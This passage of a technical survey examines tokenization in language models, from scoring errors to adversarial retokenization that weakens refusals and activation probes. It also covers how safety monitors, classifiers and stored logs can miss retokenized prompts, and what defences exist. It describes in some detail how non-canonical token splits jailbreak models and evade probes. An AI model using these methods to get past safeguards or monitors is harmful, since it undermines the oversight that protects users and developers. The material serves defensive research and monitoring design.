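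Pohl and colleagues' newer results favour canonical scoring. When they chose answers by the probability of the non-canonical tokenizations alone, accuracy was lower than with the canonical score in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. On the ARC science questions, for example, Gemma 3 27B fell from 93.4% to 81.1% with their own method, and to 52.8% with importance sampling. The 81.1% accuracy shows that the non-canonical tokenizations contain a lot of information about the answer, but they add little to what the canonical score already provides.

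There is also an objection in principle. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, argue against evaluating models on other encodings, because training never includes them. A perfectly trained model would give those sequences a probability of zero, and the sum would equal the canonical score. That is a good reason to prefer canonical scoring when the aim is to measure what a model has learned. But real models do write non-canonical sequences, so the sum is the right quantity when the aim is to predict what a model will write. (A model trained to predict varied tokenizations is a separate case. As Wolf and colleagues note, its token-level scores stop tracking the probability of the text unless one sums.)

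### Prompts that end inside a token

Much larger errors occur at the boundary between a prompt and its continuation. Phan and colleagues explain the cause with a language of two letters, A and B, and a vocabulary of three tokens, `A`, `B` and `AA`. Suppose B follows A 30% of the time. The tokenizer always takes the longest match, so in the training data the token `A` never comes before another A. Given the prompt "A", a perfectly trained model therefore predicts B with 100% probability instead of 30%, and more training data doesn't help.

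The same thing happens with real words. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo2-1B the prompt "Hello wor". The probability that the next token was `ld` was about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, the probability of `_world` was 0.03, so the model was more likely to produce "world" when the prompt didn't include the word's first three letters. "World" had always appeared as a single token in the training data, which makes `_wor` strong evidence that the word is something else.

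English prompts that end with a complete word and no trailing space avoid the problem, because tokens rarely cross from one word into the next. Ending on a complete word is less reliable in other kinds of text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, found that between 14% and 25% of word boundaries in Chinese fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token for most tokenizers.

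To measure the effect, they asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the start of the copy. The table shows how accurately Qwen3-32B continued it.

| Text | Prompt ends between tokens | Prompt ends inside a token | Inside a token, with token healing | Inside a token, with ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% | 99.1% | 100% |
| German | 89.5% | 16.4% | 83.2% | 100% |
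| Code | 88.5% | 5.1% | 94.1% | 100% |

The probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of roughly 700 to 1,900. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

These results matter for tests of memorization. A researcher who cuts a passage at a fixed number of characters will often cut through a token, and the model may then fail to continue text it has memorized. In Xu and colleagues' test, models failed even when the prompt contained the full text.

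Both remedies in the table let the model choose the last token of the prompt again. Token healing removes that token and requires the next one to start with the removed text, but sometimes removing one token isn't enough. ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, builds a tree of all the canonical sequences that cover the prompt, including those whose last token runs past its end. For "Hello wor", one branch is `Hello`, `_world`. ByteSampler adds up the probabilities of the branches to score the prompt, or samples a branch to continue it. The tree stays small because only the last few characters are ambiguous, and in their tests the method added an average of 0.72 tokens to the model's input. ByteSampler leaves out non-canonical sequences, so it corrects the error at the boundary but doesn't compute the full sum over tokenizations.

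A similar error can occur when the scored text ends partway through a token. After "natural language", Llama 3.2 gives `_processing` a probability of 0.788, but the canonical tokens of "processin" get only 0.0000135. Every text that starts with "processing" also starts with "processin", so the probability of the shorter string must be at least 0.788. The canonical score of a fragment therefore doesn't measure the probability that the output starts with it.

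Chat models mostly avoid the boundary problem because, as *SuperBPE* (2025) points out, special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. The problem can return if an evaluator writes the first words of the reply and measures how the model continues.

### The space before an answer

Multiple-choice tests have a small version of the same problem. The prompt often ends with "Answer:", and the program compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. Some evaluators put a space at the end of the prompt and score the token `D`. Others omit the space and score `_D`, which is how the tokenizer normally encodes the space and the letter.

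*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models with MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Every model was more accurate when the space was kept with the letter, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. The table also gives the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt | Accuracy, space with letter | Calibration error, space in prompt | Calibration error, space with letter |
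|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.8% | 74.6% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The differences are small but enough to change the ranking, with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct first under one convention and Qwen 2.5 72B first under the other. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, the gain in accuracy was no longer significant.

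The effect is much smaller than in Xu and colleagues' experiments, probably because the program only compares the letters with each other. If a misplaced space makes all four letters less likely by about the same factor, their ranking doesn't change.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects a prompt if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes two versions, one that scores the whole prompt and another that scores short stretches of it, so that a long normal text doesn't offset a strange passage. Developers can set the threshold using ordinary prompts. For example, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used the lowest threshold that let all of its original prompts through.

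These filters target gibberish and do not catch harmful requests written in fluent language. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one on 3,000 records of such attacks at five thresholds, and the filter flagged none of the prompts at any threshold. The attack had succeeded in 346 of the records.

A perplexity filter that receives a retokenized prompt as text gives it exactly the same score as the ordinary prompt. If the filter scores the tokens that the model receives, the unusual splits should raise the perplexity considerably. Under Llama 2, for example, the canonical tokenization of "Tokens" has about 99.6% of the word's probability. The other 51 tokenizations share the remaining 0.4%, so each adds at least 5.5 nats. But a few such splits could have little effect on the average over a long prompt, and a rare name could raise the score as much as a split word. A canonicality check on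 the same tokens gives a definite answer and doesn't need a model.

### When a canonical score is good enough

Canonical scoring is accurate enough for comparing models on ordinary prose, because the error is a fraction of a percent and similar for similar models. It is also accurate enough for ranking answers if the options are made of common words, the scores are not very close, and the space is in the right place. Evaluators can check the last two conditions with little compute by rerunning the close cases with the one-split tokenizations that Pohl and colleagues used.

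The probability of a string's canonical tokenization is a poor basis for claiming that a model is unlikely to write that string, such as a password from its training data or the name of a dangerous compound. It always underestimates the string's probability, and the error tends to be largest for rare words, which such strings often contain. If the canonical tokenization accounted for only 0.0004 of a string's total probability, a score of one in 25 million would mean a true probability of one in 10,000.

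A token ban makes the problem worse because it reduces the banned word's canonical score to zero, even if the model still writes the word using other tokens. An evaluator who tested the ban with canonical scores would conclude that the model never writes the word.

Adding more tokenizations to the sum can show that a string is more likely than its canonical score, but a partial sum can't show that the string is unlikely. To show that, an evaluator can sample from the model with its real settings and search the decoded text, which counts every tokenization. If the string doesn't appear in n independent samples, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million samples. Alternatively, the evaluator can use canonical generation, which allows only one token sequence to produce the string. The score of that sequence under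 the adjusted probabilities is the exact probability of the text.

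## Refusals, activation probes and steering on retokenized prompts

Retokenizing a harmful request can stop a model from refusing it. In OLMo-2-7B, it also defeats a classifier that otherwise detects harmful requests perfectly from the model's hidden states. The model still registers much of what the request is about, and it usually refuses again if a program adds the missing refusal signal to its hidden states.

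Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found that changing only the tokenization of a harmful request can weaken a model's refusal. Wolf and colleagues then studied the internals of the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B. The model gave no unsafe replies to their 200 harmful test prompts when the prompts were tokenized canonically. It gave unsafe replies on 22.8% of attempts when random retokenization added 21 to 40 tokens, and adversarially chosen tokenizations produced unsafe replies for 40.0% of the prompts.

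These rates depend on the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that labels replies as safe or unsafe. When the researchers read 56 replies it had labelled unsafe, only 39 complied with the harmful request. Most of the others were refusals or off topic. At that precision, the adversarial success rate would be about 28% instead of 40%. This correction is rough because the 56 replies date from before the researchers fixed a prompt-formatting error. A second judge gave lower rates for every model they tested.

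### How the probes work

An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden state. Developers are interested in probes as a safety control because the model already computes the hidden states they need. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as an effective addition to classifiers that read only the text, at least for detecting cyber misuse, but reports that probes still have trouble with inputs unlike their training data.

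Wolf and colleagues used logistic probes. If h is the hidden state, the probe calculates

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w·h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe can therefore detect a property only if it changes the hidden state along the direction w.

The researchers trained two probes on canonical prompts and then froze them, much as a developer would before applying them to incoming prompts. The refusal probe separates harmful prompts from benign ones, and the topic probe sorts harmful prompts into six groups, such as malware, fraud and weapons. Both use the hidden state from the last of the model's 32 layers, at the last token of the prompt, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

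The table gives their accuracy on 63 harmful prompts that were not in the training data. Always guessing the largest topic would score 35%.

| Tokenization | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, same depth as the adversarial one | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarially chosen | 31.7% | 58.7% |

All the test prompts are harmful, so the refusal probe's accuracy is the share of harmful prompts it detects. It missed 43 of the 63 adversarial prompts, an accuracy of 31.7%. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

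### Separating depth from adversarial choice

The adversarial tokenizations contain many more tokens than the canonical ones, and longer sequences generally do more damage. To isolate the effect of depth, the table includes random tokenizations with the same depth as the adversarial ones on each prompt. The refusal probe, which had a perfect score on canonical prompts, missed 25 prompts (two in five) with random tokenizations and 43 with adversarial ones. More than half of its failures on adversarial tokenizations would therefore be expected from random tokenizations of the same depth.

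The topic probe also did worse on random tokenizations, identifying 36 topics instead of 48, but it did no worse on adversarial ones, where it identified 37. The adversarial tokenizations thus weaken the refusal signal in particular, while the topic remains about as readable as in other tokenizations of the same depth.

The topic probe doesn't show that the model's understanding is intact. It lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and six broad topics are a crude measure of meaning. The unsafe replies are better evidence of understanding, because the model has to understand a request to carry it out.

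To test whether topic is simply a more robust property than refusal, Wolf and colleagues looked for tokenizations that made the topic probe fail instead. They succeeded on 36 of the 49 prompts whose topic the probe had identified, while the refusal probe was still correct on 90.5% of all 63 prompts. So either signal can be weakened while the other stays largely intact. The comparison is not quite even, because these tokenizations had 1.78 times as many tokens as the canonical ones, compared with 2.69 times for those that targeted refusal. The researchers also ran this test before they corrected the prompt format.

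In the same earlier data, Wolf and colleagues found that the refusal probe's confidence on a prompt's canonical tokenization barely predicted whether the attack would succeed. They scored the predictions by the probability of ranking a vulnerable prompt above a resistant one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Confidence on the canonical tokenization scored between 0.51 and 0.53. Confidence on the adversarial tokenization scored 0.85, but a developer would have that measurement only after the attack.

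### What a missing signal means

A low value of w·h could mean that the information about harm is gone, or that it has moved to a direction the probe doesn't measure. Wolf and colleagues conclude that it is gone, because a newly trained probe did no better than the frozen one on the original model. But they trained both probes on canonical prompts, and the original model's hidden states for those prompts hadn't changed, so the two probes should agree whichever explanation is right. Training a probe on retokenized prompts would be a better test.

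A probe's result also depends on which token it reads. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. When the model answered a harmful prompt, the hidden state at the end of the request still resembled those of other harmful prompts, but the one at the end of the whole prompt resembled those of other prompts the model answered. Wolf and colleagues' probe reads the last token of the whole prompt, so its failure is good evidence that the model is not about to refuse, but doesn't show whether the model represented the prompt as harmful at an earlier token.

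Other kinds of attack differ in which signals they weaken. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a model to play a persona weakened its refusal signal but not its harmfulness signal. Rewording the request did the opposite, and hiding it in code weakened both. It is unknown which of these signals, if any, retokenization weakens. If it leaves the harmfulness signal intact, a probe at the end of the request might still work, although the tokens there are also unusual.

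Chua and colleagues also found that models often detect harmful content while writing it, even when they didn't detect it in the prompt. This suggests probing the reply, which an instruction-tuned model normally writes in canonical tokens.

Applying a probe later in the prompt helps with ordinary typos. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that typos reduced a probe's detection rate by 12.0 percentage points, at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The hidden states changed greatly at the misspelled word, but the change faded quickly over the following tokens, and applying the probe after some added text closed 95% of the gap. This may not be enough for retokenized prompts. Wolf and colleagues already apply their probe after the request, and it still fails, perhaps because the unusual tokens run through the whole request rather than a few words.

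### Restoring refusal by steering

Wolf and colleagues next tested whether the model could still refuse if it received the missing signal. They took the 80 adversarial tokenizations that had drawn unsafe replies and steered the model as follows:

1. Average the hidden states at layer 16 for canonical harmful prompts, and separately for canonical benign ones.
2. Subtract the benign average from the harmful one. The result, v, is the refusal direction.
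3. Scale v to match how far canonical harmful prompts typically extend along it.
4. Add the scaled v to the hidden state at the last prompt token and at every token of the reply.

The model then refused 78.7% of the prompts, and the share of unsafe replies fell from 100% to 5.0%. The remaining replies were neither refusals nor unsafe. Adding a random direction of the same length produced no refusals and left 92.5% of the replies unsafe, so the effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the hidden state. The judge's errors also affect these figures, since some of the 80 original replies were probably not harmful, but they can hardly explain such a large difference between the two directions.

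Steering can work where the probe fails because it adds the refusal direction to the hidden state, while the probe can only detect a signal that is already there. The later layers respond to the refusal direction whether it comes from the prompt or from steering. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the adversarial tokenizations leave the model's refusal mechanism intact but fail to activate it.

Research on how steering spreads through a model makes this more plausible. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three small models towards and away from refusal. Attention scores determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one. Holding all these scores at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%. Steering mostly changes the information attention passes on, so it may not matter much that retokenization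 has changed the tokens attention draws on. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't test retokenized prompts.

Restored refusal doesn't show that the model has recognized the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that steering models along a refusal direction could make them refuse harmless requests, but under the same steering the models generally still answered no when asked whether those requests could cause harm. Wolf and colleagues' direction also made the model refuse 55.0% of benign prompts, so it is useful for studying the mechanism but far too indiscriminate to serve as a defence.

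A probe's success doesn't guarantee that steering along its direction will work either. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models in which a probe could detect false statements. Steering along the probe's direction at six strengths never turned a false answer into a correct one. Similarly, steering along selected features only partly kept forbidden words out of the Taboo descriptions.

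### Steering that a probe switches on

Developers can avoid refusing harmless prompts by steering only when the model's hidden state indicates a harmful one. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, proposed a method of this kind. In simplified form, the program replaces h with

h + f × αv,

where v is the refusal direction and α sets the strength. The switch f is 1 if the hidden state is similar enough to a direction that represents harmful prompts, and 0 otherwise. If retokenization pushes the similarity below the threshold, f is 0 and the program adds nothing, however well the steering itself would have worked.

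In Wolf and colleagues' earlier data, the refusal probe detected only 16.7% of the prompts on which the attack succeeded. Steering every prompt made the model refuse 78.7% of such prompts, but it also made the model refuse more than half of the benign ones. If only the detected prompts had been steered, and steering worked equally well on detected and undetected prompts, the model would have refused roughly 13% of the successful attack prompts (0.167 × 0.787).

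Lee and colleagues use a different detector, whose direction they derive from all the tokens of a prompt instead of only the last one. It might be either more or less robust to retokenization. Either way, a developer has to test the detector on retokenized prompts, because they can't infer its robustness from the success of the steering.

### Why refusal may not carry over

A common explanation for such failures is that safety training covers fewer forms of input than pretraining does. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call this mismatched generalization. Their main example is Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow requests in Base64, presumably because they had seen it in pretraining, but their safety training probably contained no such requests and so didn't teach them to refuse.

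Retokenized prompts don't quite fit this description, because they are missing from pretraining as well. A better explanation is that understanding and refusal both have to generalize to input that neither stage of training included, and understanding generalizes further. This would make sense if a model learns to assemble words from tokens throughout pretraining but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of canonical prompts.

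Several of Wolf and colleagues' results support this version:

- **Unsafe replies to random tokenizations.** The model answered harmful requests on 22.8% of attempts, so its understanding can survive where its refusal doesn't, even without adversarial choice.
- **Larger changes on harmful prompts.** At layer 16, they measured the squared distance between the retokenized and canonical hidden states, relative to the squared length of the canonical one. With random tokenizations, it averaged 0.66 for harmful prompts and 0.32 for benign ones. This is what one would expect if the model is ready to answer a benign prompt in either form but switches from refusing to answering on a harmful one. The two sets of prompts also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.
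- **Misspelled prompts.** Replacing eight random characters in each harmful prompt raised the rate of unsafe replies from zero to 19.5%. Refusal therefore also weakened on a different kind of unusual input.
- **Training on benign prompts alone.** Teaching the model to treat retokenized benign prompts like canonical ones reduced adversarial success only from 40.0% to 31.5%, whereas including harmful prompts in the training largely repaired refusal.

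The probe results support mismatched generalization less strongly. Both probes lost much of their accuracy on random tokenizations, and it is hard to say which lost more because they measure different things. They differ clearly only when the tokenizations are chosen adversarially, and mismatched generalization isn't needed to explain that difference. Wolf and colleagues could weaken the topic signal by choosing tokenizations for that purpose, so a deliberate search can probably weaken many signals, whether or not they come from safety training.

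Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't close the gap and may widen it if safety training doesn't expand to match. This is a reasonable concern for retokenized prompts, since larger models in a family tend to read them better. But Wolf and colleagues probed and steered only one seven-billion-parameter model. They found that adversarial tokenizations also worked on two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but didn't check whether the internal cause was the same.

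A similar gap appears when developers edit a fact stored in a model or make the model "unlearn" it. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across five models and six such techniques, 38.6% of alternative tokenizations brought back the answer the change was meant to suppress.

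## Monitors that read a different token sequence from the model

Many safety monitors encode the text again instead of reading the tokens the model processed. Re-encoding helps a classifier judge what the text means, because the classifier always gets familiar canonical tokens. But these tokens may differ from the ones the model used, which is a problem for anyone trying to work out how the model produced the text.

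### Classifiers that read text

The simplest monitor is a second language model that receives the conversation as text, encodes it with its own tokenizer and labels it safe or unsafe. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard-Gen, one of two kinds of guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team's documentation describes Qwen3Guard-Gen as a generative model that performs safety classification as an instruction-following task.

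Retokenizing a prompt doesn't change what such a classifier reads. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest this is a large advantage, since their refusal probe detected all the prompts in canonical form but missed most of the adversarial tokenizations of the same prompts.

The classifier still has to be accurate on ordinary text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares guards by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a guard flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. On seven English tests of model replies, the largest Qwen3Guard-Gen averaged 83.9 out of 100, using the better of its two settings on each test. Llama Guard 3 averaged 70.7, and the smaller ShieldGemma averaged 62.2. Classifiers also fail on prompts with altered spelling, which is a separate problem.

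A separate classifier can judge a reply before it is finished. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that judges the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model samples them. Human testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often, per query, as in an older system that judged prompts and replies separately.

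### Monitors that read tokens or activations

Qwen's other guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, takes token IDs as input and gives a verdict at each token. When it guards a model that shares Qwen3's tokenizer, it can read the exact token sequence the model generated. But a non-canonical sequence is unfamiliar input for the guard too, unless its training included such sequences.

Qwen tells developers whose model uses a different tokenizer to re-encode the text into Qwen3's vocabulary and feed it to the guard incrementally. This is harder than re-encoding a finished text, because the right token can depend on characters that haven't arrived yet. Suppose the guard uses the small vocabulary from the first section, and the text arrives as "_c" and then "at". A program that encodes each piece immediately gives the guard `_c`, `at`, which is non-canonical. If the program waits for the end of the word, it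 can send `_cat`, but the verdict comes slightly later.

Both code examples in the documentation encode a completed conversation and then pass the tokens to the guard in pieces. A developer who tests the guard this way tests it only on canonical tokens.

An activation probe needs no tokenizer, since it reads the hidden states that the model computed from its actual tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, keeps a running summary of the conversation and scores every token for harm. The researchers set the alarm threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. At that threshold, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the much larger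 model Kimi K3. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6%.

These figures don't show how well the probe handles non-canonical tokens. Alfano and colleagues trained it by passing recorded conversations through Beam, including some generated by other models. Unless those models shared Beam's vocabulary, someone had to encode their text with Beam's tokenizer, which gives canonical tokens. Developers could add retokenized copies of the training conversations with little work, because the text stays the same and the existing labels still apply.

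Finer splits may also affect how a probe combines its scores. Cunningham and colleagues train their probes on scores averaged over a sliding window of tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't make a whole conversation look harmful. A window of 16 tokens, for example, covers about 72 characters of English at 4.5 characters per token, but only 16 if every character is its own token.

Several developers use probes on real traffic or have built them for that purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* credits a Google team with adding probes to production Gemini deployments. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes another monitor, SCM, which typically probes hidden states while the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues tried their final system on Anthropic's production traffic. In that system, a probe screens every exchange, and a probe and a separate classifier together judge the exchanges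 it flags.

The two monitors tend to catch different things, so combining them makes sense, but their order matters for retokenized prompts. If unusual tokens lower the first probe's score enough, the exchange never reaches the text classifier. A low threshold for passing exchanges to the classifier reduces this risk, which hardly arises on a service that accepts only text. On a server that accepts token IDs, it would be safer to run the text classifier on every prompt or to re-encode the prompts first.

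### What a stored transcript leaves out

Investigators often work from stored transcripts, which usually contain text without token IDs. The text is enough for judging what the user and the model wrote, but not for studying the model's hidden states. For that, the investigator has to encode the text again and run the model on the resulting tokens, which may differ from the original ones.

Suppose the model wrote "cat" as two tokens, `_c` and `at`. It chose `_c`, computed new probabilities, and then chose `at`. The re-encoded transcript has the single token `_cat`, so the step between the two choices is missing, and the hidden state at `_cat` comes from a computation the model never performed during the conversation. A toy demonstration in the LessWrong discussion showed that re-encoding a transcript can produce an inaccurate record of how a model reached an answer.

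Re-encoding can also make a safety failure impossible to reproduce. If a model answers a retokenized harmful request and the log keeps only the text, an investigator who reruns the request will give the model canonical tokens. The model may well refuse, as OLMo-2-7B usually would, and a probe would find a normal refusal signal. The investigator might then attribute the original answer to chance.

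To avoid this, the log has to contain the token IDs of the prompt and the reply for every model call. The serving program vLLM can return both. According to vLLM's post on retokenization drift, its developers added this feature in version 0.10.2 for reinforcement learning, where the same mismatch was causing problems.

### Why training systems keep the original tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an update makes the model's choices more or less likely. In the basic version, the update follows the gradient of

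A × Σ log π(tₖ | prompt and earlier tokens),

where π is the model's probability, the sum runs over the tokens tₖ of the attempt, and A is positive for an attempt that scored better than average and negative for a worse one.

The tokens in the sum must be the ones the model sampled. Suppose Qwen2.5 writes "The" as `T`, `he`, but the trainer stores only the text and re-encodes it as `The`. The update then changes the probability of `The`, which the model didn't choose, instead of the probabilities of `T` and of `he` after `T`. The text and the reward are the same, so nothing looks wrong. Hugging Face warns that the code doesn't crash, but the training signal becomes unreliable.

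Trainers often correct small mismatches by reweighting each token by the ratio of its probabilities under two versions of the model. vLLM points out that this can't fix retokenization, because the two sequences don't match token for token. Dong and Qin prove a more general result for a simplified model that writes only the strings aa, ab, ba and bb. They compare two tokenizations:

- **One token per string.** The model has one table of scores for all four strings. If it samples ab, the update lowers the score of every other string in proportion to its probability. With probabilities of 10% for ba and 30% for bb, an update of size 0.5 lowers their scores by 0.05 and 0.15. This makes ba about 10% more likely relative to bb.
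- **One token per letter.** The model has separate tables for the first letter, for the letter after a and for the letter after b. Sampling ab doesn't involve the last of these, so the ratio of ba to bb stays the same, however the trainer weights the update.

Unless ba and bb are equally likely, the two updates can therefore agree only if both are zero. A real network shares its parameters between all such choices, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

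The usual solution is to carry the sampled token IDs through the whole system, a principle called token-in, token-out. NVIDIA's *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adopts it to avoid the mismatch. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also from NVIDIA, places a program between the agent and the model to record the token IDs of every call, so the agent can keep working with text.

Agents make this harder because they can call the model many times in a single task. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) says that a typical programming task takes 30 to 50 calls, and that training on them as one long sequence needs about a tenth of the computation of training on each separately. But the calls can be combined this way only if each prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the previous prompt and reply.

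*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring the original tokens afterwards can cause a new mismatch. Suppose the model writes `h`, `aving`, but the software re-encodes this as `hav`, `ing` in the prompt for the next call, so the model bases its next reply on `hav`, `ing`. If the trainer then puts `h`, `aving` back into that prompt, it evaluates the reply in a context that the model never read. Training records and safety logs therefore both need each call's actual prompt tokens as well as the original tokens of the earlier replies.

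The system from He and colleagues joins two calls only if their tokens match exactly, and otherwise starts a new training sample. This can distort the rewards if the trainer averages over samples. Suppose two attempts at a task earn rewards of 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5. If mismatches split the successful attempt into three samples, the average over samples becomes 0.75. The successful attempt then gets half as much credit, only because its text happened to re-encode into different tokens. He and colleagues recommend averaging over attempts instead.

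### The effect on a training update

Dong and Qin measured how much a change of tokenization alters a single training update. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B solve three-digit additions and computed two updates from the same batch of eight answers. The first used the tokens the model sampled. For the second, they split one randomly chosen token in each answer into two, which changed about one token in 25. They compared the distance between these updates with the distance between updates on two different batches, adjusting for the length of the updates.

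The ratio was 0.556, so the splits moved the update a little over half as far as replacing the whole batch did. Splitting about a third of the tokens raised it to 0.945. The position of the split also matters. Splitting the earliest possible token in each answer moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest, though the tokens themselves also differed.

These results show that training is sensitive to tokenization, but they don't show that ordinary re-encoding does this much damage. The experiment split one token in 25, about fifty times the highest rate at which Dong and Qin found re-encoding to change a model's output. Re-encoding also mostly merges tokens rather than splitting them.

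The effect on final accuracy is uncertain. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on a fixed set of answers to school maths problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the sampled tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true difference could be zero.

Dong and Qin's planned analysis gave a clearer lead of 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But it favours the sampled tokens by leaving out two pairs in which the model trained on them did very badly, so Dong and Qin emphasize the result for all 18 pairs. The differences are also small compared with the noise in training, since changing only the order of the data produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Nobody has clearly shown that re-encoding lowers final accuracy, so the argument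 for keeping token IDs is that doing so gives the right update.

### Re-encoding prompts or refusing token IDs

A server that accepts token IDs can decode every prompt and encode it again before the model reads it. This converts every retokenized prompt, whatever its depth, to the canonical tokenization and takes almost no compute compared with running the model. Refusals and probes then operate under the conditions in which developers normally test them.

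The server has to handle special tokens separately when it re-encodes a prompt. Chat formats use these tokens to mark, for example, the end of a user's turn, but the same characters can also appear as ordinary tokens. Because both versions decode to the same text, decoding and re-encoding the whole prompt may turn ordinary text into a real marker, making part of a user's message look like an instruction from someone else. The server can prevent this by leaving the special tokens unchanged and re-encoding only the stretches between them as plain text.

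Refusing token IDs altogether has the same effect on prompts, but it also blocks training systems that need to send the model's earlier tokens back unchanged, and tools that use token IDs to handle prompts ending partway through a word. A provider could accept token IDs from those users and only text from everyone else.

Both measures apply only to what enters the model, not to the non-canonical sequences that it writes itself.

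### Using a canonicality check

A canonicality check alerts the operator to unusual input, which re-encoding alone does not do. It detects a single moved token boundary as reliably as a prompt split into individual characters.

A check that flags every non-canonical sequence is a poor test of a model's output, because models also produce these sequences when there is no attack. Suppose 1% of innocent conversations contain one and one conversation in 100,000 is an attack. The check would then flag about 1,000 innocent conversations for every attack. The ratio would be higher in languages where models produce non-canonical sequences more often.

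LMSYS had this problem with software that looks for errors in training records. A strict token comparison would have flagged harmless retokenizations, so the software compares the special tokens and then the decoded text between them. This method finds formatting errors well, but it can't detect a retokenized prompt.

Checking prompts can raise false alarms too, because a program that follows the token-in, token-out rule sends the model's earlier replies back in the next prompt, including any accidental non-canonical tokenizations. The server should apply the strict check only to text from users and tools. For the model's replies, it can compare the tokens with its own record of what the model wrote. It shouldn't rely on a label in the prompt to identify those replies, since a user could mark any text as the model's.

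The points where two pieces of text meet also need care, because encoding the pieces together can give different tokens from encoding them separately. Dong and Qin found this at 19 of 8,564 places in maths solutions where a calculator's result follows text written by the model. For example, encoding the pieces together can join an equals sign to a minus sign after it. In such cases, software that encodes the pieces separately would fail a check that encodes them together, even though nobody has tampered with the text.

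Instead of rejecting a flagged prompt, the server can log the original token IDs, re-encode the text and run the ordinary safety controls on the result. An innocent user notices nothing, and the operator has a record of the unusual input.

### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token* proposes a test that appears to need less computation: divide the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. The test is meant to detect text in ciphers and other encodings. Tokenizers have few long tokens for such text, so they split it into short pieces. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 in a simple cipher, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

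The study took about 20,000 English prompts, encoded each in five ways and chose the best threshold for each of four tokenizers. The thresholds ranged from 2.69 characters per token for Qwen 3 to 2.92 for GPT-4o, and the filter separated plain from encoded prompts with at least 99.7% accuracy. These prompts were all in canonical tokens, so the result doesn't show that the filter detects retokenization. A filter that tokenizes the text itself can't detect retokenization, because it counts the canonical tokens instead of the ones the model reads.

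If the filter were applied to the token IDs that the model receives, it would catch only large changes. If ordinary English averages 4.5 characters per token and retokenization multiplies the number of tokens by 3.62, the average falls to 4.5 / 3.62, or about 1.24, which is far below every threshold. The table shows what happens to a 450-character prompt as the number of tokens rises.

| Tokens | Characters per token | Below the thresholds? |
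|---|---|---|
| 100 (canonical) | 4.50 | No |
| 101 | 4.46 | No |
| 110 | 4.09 | No |
| 150 | 3.00 | No |
| 170 | 2.65 | Yes |
| 362 | 1.24 | Yes |

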